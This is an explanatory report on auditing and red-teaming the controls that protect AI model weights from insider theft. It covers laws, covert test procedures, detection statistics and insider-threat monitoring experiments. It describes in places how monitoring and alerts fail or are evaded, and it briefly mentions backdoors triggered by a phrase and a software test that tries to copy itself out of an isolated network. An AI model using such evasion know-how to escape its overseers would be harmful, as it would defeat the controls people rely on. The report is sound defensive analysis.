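For each logged copy of the weights, a script can check that two people other than the requester approved the copy before it was made. Because the script checks the whole log instead of a sample, it gives an exact count of exceptions among the logged entries. The developer can run it every night and find a missing approval the next morning instead of at the end of the year.

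Machine checks are also easy to repeat. Two auditors who run the same script on the same log should get the same count, and next year's auditor can compare results with theirs. A simulated theft is harder to repeat because staff who have been through one will behave differently the next time. Machine checks also intrude little on people's work, since they use existing records and don't require anyone to deceive a colleague.

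However, the count covers only logged events. If a developer keeps weights in five places and logs only four of them, neither a sample of 60 entries nor a check of all 10,000 will detect a copy taken from the fifth.

An auditor can look for systems missing from the security team's inventory by comparing it with records that other teams keep. The cloud provider's bills show how much storage the company pays for, finance records show which machines it bought, and network logs show how much data each machine sent. A large block of storage that appears on a bill but not in the inventory deserves an explanation. This comparison would probably miss a compressed copy of the weights on a laptop, but it does not rely on the memory or honesty of whoever wrote the inventory.

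The script's rule may also be too narrow, because it can confirm that an approval exists but not that the approver read the request. Checking how quickly each request was approved would partly address this, since an approver who accepts a long request within five seconds has almost certainly not read it.

### Rules that staff bypass

An auditor can find every document in order at a site where staff routinely work around the rules. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects examples of failures from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Because the examples were deliberately chosen as failures, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and none involves AI. They do show which kinds of failure an audit would catch.

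In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff passed through two radiation detectors in the hallway to the vault. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the more sensitive detector, so staff switched it off, and every insider knew which day to choose. An inspector who came on a random working day would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding both detectors running. If the institute had logged the detector's status, an auditor who checked the log for 25 random working days would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of missing every Thursday. Records covering a whole year work best for catching controls that staff switch off on a schedule, which a single visit or exercise is likely to miss.

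Records are less useful when a control depends on people paying attention. In 2012, three protesters crossed four layers of fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, and set off several intrusion detectors. Nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had been hammering for some time on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards used to check alarms had been broken for months. If the control statement had been "sensors detect intruders and raise an alarm", an auditor could have recorded the control as operating effectively that night.

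The equivalent for weights is an unread alert about an unusual transfer. A developer can reduce this risk by specifying the response in the control statement, for example by requiring a named person to investigate each alert within an hour and record the outcome. The auditor can then sample alerts and check the response times against that limit. A tired analyst could still meet the limit by closing every alert as a false alarm.

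Some personnel files are wrong. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Before the attack, counterterrorism officials who had seen his emails to a foreign extremist checked his performance reviews, which were all positive. His superiors had been under pressure not to give poor ratings because the Army was short of middle-ranking officers. The officials did not speak to his colleagues, who had heard him justify suicide bombing. An auditor who examines the vetting files of people with access to weights but never interviews their colleagues could make the same mistake.

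The 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland is the most troubling case for two-person approval. The vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and stole £26 million. The rule existed, covered the vault and operated as designed, so an audit would have found no fault with it. Bunn and Sagan also report that conspiracies between insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. Yet none of the nuclear security experts whom Bunn and Eben Harrell surveyed rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

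They also describe how the company that guarded Y-12, whose pay depended on test results, received "outstanding" scores in mock attacks until 2003, along with $2.2 million in bonuses. Government inspectors later found that its managers had told the guards, up to three weeks in advance, which buildings the attackers would target. A developer that knows which records or dates an auditor will choose could prepare in a similar way. Auditors should therefore choose the records and dates themselves and announce them as late as they can.

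### What laws and pledges require

Auditors have an incentive to report fewer problems, because the company under audit normally chooses and pays them and may not rehire one who finds too many. Illinois is the first US state to set rules on this for frontier AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

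The Act covers insider theft by requiring each of these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The auditor checks compliance with this part of the Act and must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

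The Act's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" could hardly fail an audit. A promise to require two approvals for every copy of the weights would give the auditor something definite to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a lot of vague wording in the frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that it limits what regulators can verify. The Act also leaves "unreleased" undefined. The word most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers already use through an API, but a developer could argue that it covers only models not yet on the market.

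Outsiders will probably learn little about weight security from these audits. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, and details of how it guards its weights are likely to qualify. The Act's duty to report incidents is also narrow, because unauthorised access to weights, or exfiltration of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An employee who copied a model and sold it would not trigger that duty unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

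Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as generally tracking California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Like the Illinois Act, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The main difference is the Illinois Act's audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its most significant departure from the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither California nor New York requires an audit, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies.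 The law firms are more likely to be right, since they were comparing the statutes for clients.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, so a regulator sees the document even if it isn't published. They also commit to specifying which attackers their security should withstand, and the Code lists insiders among those attackers. The Code is therefore more explicit about staff than the American laws, which mention only "internal parties".

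The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes furthest in specifying who should check whom. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers. The company runs internal controls, an internal team checks that they operate as intended, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems that the team and the auditor or evaluator find. The signatories include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

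These layers would amount to a reasonable attestation scheme if companies applied them to weight security. But the controls Mascellino describes concern models' capabilities and alignment, the cyber, biological and chemical risks they pose, and whether they break into systems. He mentions neither the theft of weights nor employees. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Internal checking alone would be a change for some developers, at least on paper, since seven of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero for internal audit.

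## Showing by simulated insiders that the controls work

An audit can show that a developer's controls were running all year, but not that they would stop an employee determined to take the weights. RAND expects a developer at SL3 to test that by hiring an outside team to attack it. The team must have the skill to imitate a capable attacker and the money for complicated attacks. It can read the design and code of the systems that protect the weights, and request any further access that would let it test another part of them. Its members are also "given employee credentials" so they can act as insiders.

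RAND wants two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The red team tests each layer on its own, and a failure of either counts as a failure of the whole system. For example, suppose the two layers are two-person approval for exports and a cap on outgoing data. If a tester gets an improper export approved but is then blocked by the cap, the developer still fails the test, even though nothing was taken.

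The layers also need to be tested separately because few attempts may get past the first one. If two-person approval stops nine attempts in ten, ten attempts from start to finish will test the cap only once on average. Some attempts therefore have to start with the tester already past two-person approval.

RAND doesn't specify how many attempts the team should make or how quickly defenders should notice them. It suggests hiring people with a record of finding software vulnerabilities, but an insider may not need that skill. Knowing how colleagues work helps an insider most, and a newly hired hacker, however skilled, doesn't have that knowledge.

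The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. The ranking deserves some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

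### Five formats for an exercise

The cheapest format is a discussion exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary theft. Someone asks who would see an alert at two in the morning and who could suspend the insider's account. The discussion quickly exposes missing phone numbers and disagreements about authority, but it provides no evidence of what the systems would do.

The security team can also inject log events, feeding made-up records of misuse into the monitoring system to see whether an alert appears. If the analysts don't know about the test, it also shows how they handle the alert. A team can run hundreds of these tests in a week. However, the results apply to a real theft only if it would leave the same records, and a thief who found an unlogged copy of the weights would leave none.

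In an open test, a tester carries out real actions while the defenders watch. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls this kind of collaboration between attackers and defenders "purple teaming". If an expected alert doesn't appear, the two sides can find out why on the spot. But defenders who know an attack is coming will pay more attention than usual.

Covert tests remove that advantage. An outside team is independent and brings fresh ideas, but it has to learn what any employee already knows. Its clumsy searching may trigger alerts that a real insider would avoid, which could make detection look better than it is.

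A briefed employee avoids most of this problem. They know the systems and which colleagues approve requests quickly, and their account has a normal history. But they aren't angry, frightened or in debt, so their colleagues have no change in behaviour to notice. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees were convicted of exfiltration. An exercise with a contented employee may therefore underestimate how much colleagues would help to detect a real insider.

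| Format | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff know who should do what | Whether any system would raise an alert |
| Injected log events | Alerts work when the right records arrive | Whether a real theft would produce those records |
| Open test | Real actions produce records and alerts | Whether busy defenders would notice |
| Covert test by an outside team | Systems and staff caught these attempts by a stranger with a staff account | Whether they would catch someone who knows the workplace |
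| Covert test by a briefed employee | Systems and staff caught these attempts by someone with real inside knowledge | Other routes, and the behaviour of someone with a real motive |

To test a claim about insiders, the best choice is probably a briefed employee directed by an outside team. ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Union's guide to covert tests of banks and other financial firms, offers some support. It favors external testers, partly because internal ones know what the firm can detect. A simulated insider needs that knowledge, even though it would spoil a test that simulates outside hackers. When a firm uses its own staff, the ECB recommends that at least one experienced external test manager join them.

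RAND adds an automated test at SL4, in which software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. This could reveal within hours that someone has opened a connection by mistake, whereas an annual exercise might not reveal it for months. It tests the network's isolation but not the people who approve requests or read alerts.

### A covert exercise from start to finish

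A developer that wants to know whether a research engineer could steal a model's weights could adapt TIBER-EU, a procedure banks use to test their live systems without telling most of their staff.

Before the exercise begins, a senior executive signs a document that names the testers, the systems they may touch, the dates and the actions they may not take. Under TIBER-EU, the firm's management approves the scope, and the ECB wants the contract to forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. The ban is sensible, but it means the test doesn't cover how easily someone could recruit an insider, only what a recruited insider does with their access. RAND suggests a partial substitute at SL3, in which the security team stages suspicious approaches to employees and checks whether the employees report them.

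The developer then chooses a role and gives the tester the same permissions as people in that job. Extra permissions would make the theft too easy, and a new account might stand out because it has no history. The tester may still get stuck, since a real insider can wait years for an opportunity and a tester has only weeks. TIBER-EU deals with this through "leg-ups", information or access that the organisers give the tester so that the test can continue. The organisers log each one, so readers of the results can see how far the tester got without help.

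The ECB says that a leg-up should not switch off a security control or lead directly to the target. This rule keeps the test realistic, but it makes it harder to test whether each layer holds when all the others have failed, as RAND demands. To satisfy both, a developer could run one realistic attempt from start to finish, then separate tests that each start with the tester already past a different layer.

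The target is a stand-in file, because using real weights could turn a tester's mistake into an actual leak. The stand-in has to match the weights in everything the controls respond to, including size, format, storage, permissions and labels. A 1 GB stand-in might fall below a limit that would stop a 1 TB model. If the file lacks the label that triggers monitoring, the tester may escape notice for a reason that wouldn't help a real thief. The developer should also own the destination the file is sent to.

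The stand-in needs to be where people normally work with weights. On a server that nobody has reason to visit, it would be a decoy, and an alarm there would show only that the decoy works. RAND recommends decoys at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, though it notes that many experts believe they are ineffective. An exercise is a reasonable way to test whether decoys work, provided the tester doesn't know where they are.

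Only a small group knows about the exercise. TIBER-EU calls this group the control team and places some of its members at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so if an analyst catches the tester and wants to call the police, the request reaches somebody who knows it is a test. Everyone else counts as a defender, including the staff of outside suppliers.

Under TIBER-EU, the control team can also halt the exercise at any time if the test might damage a system, and can suspend it if a real intrusion comes to light. A developer should add a rule that the exercise stops if the tester comes close to copying real weights. If a defender has definitely caught the tester, the control team can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the two sides can continue together openly.

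During the exercise, the tester records every action and when it happened. Under TIBER-EU, the active phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the defenders learn about it only when it ends. The testers then have four weeks to deliver their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write theirs, which lists the steps they detected and the log entries that prove it. The two sides go through the attack together, step by step. This shows whether an undetected action left no record, left a record that triggered no alert, or triggered an alert that somebody dismissed, and each of these problems needs a different repair.

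The firm must then produce a plan that gives the root cause of each weakness, the repair, the person responsible and the expected completion date. UK regulators run a similar programme called CBEST, and the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* advises firms to check that their repairs work and reduce their exposure. For a developer, the simplest check is to repeat the failed step and then try a variation on it, because a repair may stop only the exact actions that the tester used.

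If preparation takes the six months that TIBER-EU allows, the full procedure of preparation, active testing and closure takes more than a year, not counting the time needed to choose scenarios. A developer may have replaced the model by then. Developers could run smaller exercises, each aimed at one role and one route, several times a year and a long covert test only occasionally.

### What counts as a catch

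"We caught the tester" can mean several things, so the organisers need to define the outcomes before the exercise starts:

- An attempt is blocked if a control prevents the tester from taking the stand-in file.
- An attempt is detected if monitoring or a colleague flags it as possible misuse.
- Time to detection runs from the tester's first unauthorised action to the moment when a person recognises the problem. An unread alert doesn't stop the clock.
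- A response is correct if staff suspend the right access, stop any transfer, preserve the evidence and tell the people who need to know.

Blocking and detection need separate scores. If a control blocks an attempt but nobody notices, the insider can come back the next day and try something else. Detection without blocking can still protect the weights, but only if staff act quickly enough:

time to detection + time to respond < time for enough data to leave

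An insider may need to steal only a tenth of the weight file, or less. Copying that much out could take months under a strict output cap, so an alert in the first week would come before the theft was complete. Over an ordinary fast connection, it could take minutes, and the same alert would come after the theft.

Combining the outcomes into one score can hide successful thefts. Suppose that controls block six of ten attempts and monitoring detects three of the other four, but detects one of those three too late to stop it. The developer could truthfully report that it "blocked or detected" nine of the ten attempts, even though two would have succeeded in stealing the weights.

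### How many catches are enough

The formula for a clean audit sample also applies to exercises, with each caught attempt counted as a clean record. If defenders catch all *n* attempts, the result supports a detection rate above 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95 per cent confidence. A similar calculation gives the lower bound when they miss one.

| Attempts | Detection rate supported if defenders catch all | Detection rate supported if they miss one |
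|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 37% | Above 14% |
| 10 | Above 74% | Above 61% |
| 59 | Above 95% | Above 92% |

A company that misses more than half of all thefts could still catch three out of three simulated ones. The chance is about 6 per cent if its true detection rate is 40 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if the rate is 50 per cent.

Few organisations will run 59 full covert attempts. TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios per test, and a test every three years is the norm. A bank running the minimum of three each time would need nearly sixty years to reach 59. Developers can get larger numbers from injected log events and automated attempts, but these tests support claims only about the parts of the system they cover.

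The figures in the table also assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts that use similar scenarios are not. Suppose a tester makes the same large transfer from the same kind of account 59 times. If the alert rule covers that transfer, it will probably catch all 59, and the developer will know roughly what it knew after the first. It will still know very little about whether the controls would catch a slow transfer or one from an administrator's account.

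Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If an exercise has *k* scenarios with *m* attempts each, and *r* measures how similar the results within a scenario are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then the number of independent attempts it is worth is about

*k* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, 60 attempts split evenly across six scenarios are worth about 11 independent ones, and a perfect record supports a detection rate above 76 per cent instead of 95. If *r* is 1, they are worth only six, and the figure falls to 61 per cent. Nobody knows the value of *r* for insider exercises, so a developer should report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of attempts. Varying the role, route, speed, time of day and tester makes the attempts more independent. Leaving a few months between them also helps, because defenders who have just been through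 an exercise will be unusually alert.

Even 59 well-varied attempts give only an average over the scenarios the organisers thought of, and a thief doesn't choose a route at random. If defenders catch every attempt on nine routes and none on the tenth, their average is 90 per cent, but an insider who knows about the tenth route will get away every time. The result for the worst route is therefore more useful than the average. A single successful theft of the stand-in disproves a claim that staff cannot take the weights by the tested route.

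### What banks, nuclear sites and airports have learned

Banking has the most developed system of covert testing. Malicious insiders were among the most common simulated attackers in the 13 CBEST tests that the Bank of England reviewed for 2025, alongside state actors and organised criminals. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Weaknesses included overly broad access permissions, poor separation between development and production systems, badly tuned alerts and a limited ability to detect data exfiltration.

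These are regulated institutions that know they are targets, so their trouble with exfiltration is a warning to AI developers. The results don't give a detection rate, though, because the Bank of England doesn't break them down by type of attacker or say how many firms had each weakness. The firms had also rated their own use of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers) above target in every area. Threat intelligence differs from monitoring, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of self-assessment.

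The banking programmes give regulators a large role. A test manager from the authority follows each TIBER-EU test and can refuse to recognise it if someone breaks its secrecy or the firm doesn't conduct it in the right spirit. In the UK, a regulator can also request a test after an incident to check that the firm's repairs worked, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

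However, a bank cannot pass or fail a TIBER-EU test. At the end, the authority attests that the bank followed the rules, whatever the testers managed to do. The ECB designed the test this way so that firms would learn from their weaknesses, and firms may well be more honest when they aren't graded. If an AI developer adopted the same approach and said it had "completed" an insider exercise, outsiders would still need the results to know whether the tester managed to steal the file.

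The secrecy of a test needs protection from the organisation being tested, as mock attacks at the Y-12 nuclear site showed. The managers who tipped off the guards beforehand worked for a company whose pay depended on the scores. Something similar could happen at a developer if the head of monitoring sat on the control team and their bonus depended on the detection rate. It would be safer for someone with no stake in the result to choose the date and target.

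The timing of a performance test can also decide its result. At the Russian institute where staff switched off the more sensitive radiation detector on Thursdays, a worker carrying a small, harmless test source down the hallway might have set off an alarm on Wednesday but not on Thursday. An exercise for weights should therefore let the briefed employee choose when to act, since picking a good moment is one of the main things an insider can do that an outsider can't.

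The best-known covert tests took place at US airports in 2015. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. This widely quoted figure needs some care because it came from officials who had been briefed on a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) added that government officials had confirmed the results.

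The inspector general never gave the number in public. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress that November, Roth (2015) said that the results were classified and called them "disappointing and troubling". He also contradicted news reports of "red teams" at dozens of airports, saying that his office had tested eight airports, using auditors with no special knowledge or training. The figure of 67 in 70 is probably right, but it comes from unnamed officials and not from a published report.

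If the result is right, it is much more conclusive than a good result would be from an exercise of similar size for model weights. Three catches in 70 attempts would rule out a detection rate above about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The attempts weren't fully independent, because many took place at the same airport, but Roth said the results were consistent across all eight airports.

A common objection to such tests, that the testers are unrealistically good, would be weaker for model weights than for checkpoints, because a real insider knows the protocols. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, called its own red team "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were. The objection doesn't apply to the 2015 tests if the testers were ordinary auditors.

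In one of the 2015 tests, a metal detector raised an alarm, but the screener who then searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back. A test of the detector alone would have counted as a success, which is why Roth stressed that his office had tested the checkpoint as a whole. The failures involved technology, procedures and human error, and some layers of security were missing.

The airport tests also show that testing achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it finds. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014 and found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment in between. The TSA also had no process for finding out why its equipment failed tests. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

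After the 2015 results, the department changed the TSA's leadership, training and procedures. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* (2017) reports that, after a new round of tests in 2017, ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80 per cent and was told that this was "in the ballpark". That may be an improvement on the 95 per cent from 2015, but both figures come from leaks and the two rounds may have differed in difficulty. A developer that wants to show progress should repeat some scenarios each year and publish how it scored them.

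### Red teams from the government

A developer that hires its own red team has the same conflict of interest as one that hires its own auditor. Private testers may also be unable to imitate a foreign intelligence service, which has long experience of recruiting and directing insiders. RAND recognises this at SL4, where it wants a red team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

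Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government organise the exercises. Teams from the intelligence community would test the security of developers' infrastructure, while private companies would try to corrupt the models' training. Their main concern is secret tampering, such as planting hidden behaviour that a particular phrase activates, but they list insiders among the main threats. Many systems that protect a model from tampering also protect it from theft. An intelligence team with staff credentials and a file standing in for the weights could test protection against both in one exercise.

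The proposal would bring in testers who know how hostile intelligence services operate and don't depend on the developer for future contracts. But the developer would have to show a government agency where its defences are weak, and some companies may not trust the agency with that knowledge. The results could also be classified, as the airport results were. The government might then learn whether an insider could take the weights, while customers, investors and other countries would learn only that a test had taken place.

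## How well monitoring detects misuse by authorised staff

An insider exercise shows whether monitoring caught one tester on one route. Researchers have also tested monitoring on its own by adding simulated misuse to the activity records of thousands of office workers. These tests measure both the detection rate (the share of misuse flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of innocent activity flagged). None of the main tests involved model weights. Many of the simulated insiders were gathering documents unrelated to their jobs, which is probably easier to spot than a researcher copying a model they work on every day.

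### How logs become alerts

The simplest alerts come from fixed rules. *Insider-threat detection* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CITD that three multinational companies tried out. One rule raises an alert if the same username connects from two places at once, and another if someone plugs in an unapproved storage device. Rules are easy to explain and audit, but they catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

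Anomaly detection looks for unusual activity. CITD keeps two profiles for each employee, one of that person's past behaviour and one of everybody in the same role. Every day it counts things such as how many new files the person opened, and it raises an alert if the day differs too much from the usual pattern. Comparing people with their own past won't detect someone who has misbehaved since joining, because the software has learned to treat the misbehaviour as normal. Comparing them with colleagues can detect that person, but it also tends to flag anyone with an unusual job.

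CITD then looks for changes in the pattern of alerts. An employee who sets off one minor alert a day for two weeks may deserve more attention than someone who sets off a single larger one. This helps against insiders who know how the system works and try to stay just below its limits.

Finally, an analyst reviews the flagged activity alongside the person's job and projects, and either dismisses the alert or starts an inquiry. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct. A high score may mean that the day was unusual for that person, or that the person differs from those the software learned from.

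### Simulated thieves in two real companies

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, ran the first of the two main experiments on real company data. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, recorded 284 days of traffic on a company's internal network, covering 91 million actions by more than 3,900 people. They built 76 detectors, each for one kind of activity. For example, one detector raised an alert when someone used a printer on another floor, because 95 per cent of the documents that people printed over six weeks went to a printer on their own floor. A statistical model combined the alerts into a daily threat score between 0 and 1 for each person, using probabilities supplied by three experts on insider cases. The system, ELICIT, flagged anyone who scored above 0.5.

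A red team then acted out five scenarios inspired by real cases, using their own staff accounts on the live network. An intermediary added each theft to the records and told the researchers only which month to search. ELICIT flagged the culprits on 16 of the 19 days they were active (84 per cent). On 15 of those 16 days, the culprit had the highest or second-highest score in the company. ELICIT also flagged an average of 23 innocent people a day out of 1,548, a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent.

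ELICIT caught five out of six thefts when the results are counted by theft instead of by day. The theft it missed on every day is the most relevant to model weights, because the tester was taking proprietary software from an internal repository. The sensors recorded the activity, but the researchers had built their detectors for documents and had none for that server. They excluded two other attempts because a wrong setting on a tester's machine had sent the traffic around the sensors. Excluding them was reasonable in a test of the detection method, but a company protecting its weights would have to count both as misses, which makes the result five out of eight.

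Two features of the design also limit what the result can show about weights. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't record traffic to or from the internet, so they tested whether ELICIT could spot someone gathering information, not sending it out. The intermediary needed to separate each theft from the tester's normal work, so testers had to keep the two apart, which a real insider doesn't have to do.

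DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded a larger series of tests of a system called PRODIGAL. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes tests on the records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation, where software on each workstation logged around 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team led by CERT, an insider-threat research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, added fictional misuse to the records of real people whose normal activity fitted the scenario. The researchers learned which records contained the added misuse only after they had submitted their results.

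In the data for September 2012, 13 people misbehaved on a total of 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day). In the main scenario, three insiders worked together to steal intellectual property and start a company. Two of PRODIGAL's methods gave very different results.

| Method | AUC | Misuse days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector, comparing each day with the person's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
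| Detector designed for a group theft led by one ambitious employee | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector has a nearly perfect AUC, which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen day of misuse higher than a randomly chosen innocent day. But analysts have time to check only the highest-scoring user-days. An analyst who checked the top 500 for the month, about 17 a day, would have found three days of misuse with the general detector and 43 with the specialised one. A developer that reports only an AUC therefore gives little indication of how many thieves its analysts would find.

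The specialised detector did well because it was built on a roughly correct guess about the kind of theft. It excluded 33 of the 98 misuse days because they didn't fit its assumptions, and the general detector eventually found more misuse days in total. A developer protecting weights knows fairly precisely which theft it fears, so it makes sense to build specialised detectors first and use general ones as a backup.

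Reducing the general detector to a few obvious warning signs would be a mistake, though, because its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when Senator and colleagues removed the 29 of its 83 measurements that varied least. Combining methods also helps a company that can't know in advance which one will work. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) ran a combination of detectors over 16 months of real data with unknown scenarios added. The combination performed within 5 per cent of the best individual detectors chosen with hindsight.

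The main objection to both experiments is that the misuse was invented, so its realism depends on the people who invented it. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe writing fictional narratives to decide what to insert into real records. Erola and colleagues argue that this practice may distort how effective a system appears. They instead ran CITD on unaltered company data and asked the companies' analysts to judge the alerts. This avoids relying on invented misuse, but nobody knows how many real cases the software missed.

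### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer watches 3,000 staff accounts and its software judges each one once a week. That makes 156,000 judgements a year. If the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, the software raises about 156 false alarms. If real misuse happens in one account in one week of the year, and the detection rate is 80 per cent, the expected number of real alerts is 0.8. The share of alerts that are real is then

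real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alarms) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 156) ≈ 0.5%

or about 1 in 200. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost everyone is innocent, even a very small false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. The result depends heavily on how many people the developer watches:

| Accounts watched | False alarm rate per account per week | False alarms a year | Alerts that are real |
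|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 1,560 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 156 | About 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 1% | 52 | About 1 in 70 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5 | About 1 in 8 |

If the developer watches only the 100 people who can reach the weights, an analyst has good reason to take every alert seriously. But this works only if the thief is one of the 100. An administrator who can grant themselves access, or an engineer who maintains the logging software, may not be among them. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the thief is somebody else, the chance of catching the thief falls from 80 to 56 per cent. The developer should also watch everyone who could give themselves access to the weights or switch off the controls, even if that makes the list a few times longer.

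A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic compared with the older experiments. ELICIT's rate was 1.5 per cent per person per day, or about 6,000 false alarms over 260 working days. If one person at that company had committed a one-day theft during the year, about 1 alert in 7,000 would have been real. Later systems may do better. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that detected 60 per cent of malicious insiders with an investigation budget of 0.1 per cent.

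The workload may be manageable, since 156 false alarms a year is only three a week. The greater danger is that analysts get used to dismissing alerts, because in most years every alert would be false. Maloof and Stephens are less worried about this, because analysts who could see a person's history and job cleared false alarms quickly. They also argue that organisations with national security at stake will tolerate more false alarms because missing an insider does so much harm.

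A second check can make the remaining alerts much more likely to be real. If it clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones, the 156 false alarms fall to about 8, and 1 alert in 12 is real. The second check needs different information from the first, such as whether the person's manager had assigned the work, because a check that uses the same logs in the same way will probably repeat the same mistakes.

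A slow theft gives monitoring more chances to detect it. A system with a 30 per cent chance of catching a theft in any one week has a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once in ten weeks, if the weeks are independent. But they are not independent if the system consistently misses that kind of theft. ELICIT missed the theft of software on both days for the same reason, and would probably have missed it on later days too.

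### Synthetic data and language models

Few companies will share their staff's activity logs, so most researchers use CERT, a dataset that simulates an organisation's emails, logins, file use and web browsing. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) described simulating such data as a pragmatic answer to the lack of real data. Detectors score very well on CERT, but those scores are weak evidence of how they would perform at a real company.

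*Chimera* (2025) asked five security experts to rate samples from several datasets for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. CERT scored 1.78, largely because the text in its records is close to random words. A dataset from real people in a competition scored 4.25, and Chimera's own simulation, in which language models play the employees of three organisations, scored 4.20. Three of four detectors trained on CERT flagged everything in the new data, innocent or not. Detectors also usually lost accuracy when moved between Chimera's simulated technology company, financial firm and medical institution. A developer that buys a detector trained on another company's logs should therefore expect to retrain it.

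Language models are the main addition to monitoring in the past two years. They can read emails, chat messages and login records together, and a company can use them without first training a detector on examples of misuse. On one version of the CERT dataset, Li and colleagues' system detected 98.7 per cent of the misuse with a false alarm rate of 2.2 per cent, and 93 per cent of its alerts were real. However, the researchers had removed most of the innocent records from the sample, and the published rates imply that misuse made up about 24 per cent of what remained. If misuse were one record in 10,000, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that about 1 alert in 220 was real.

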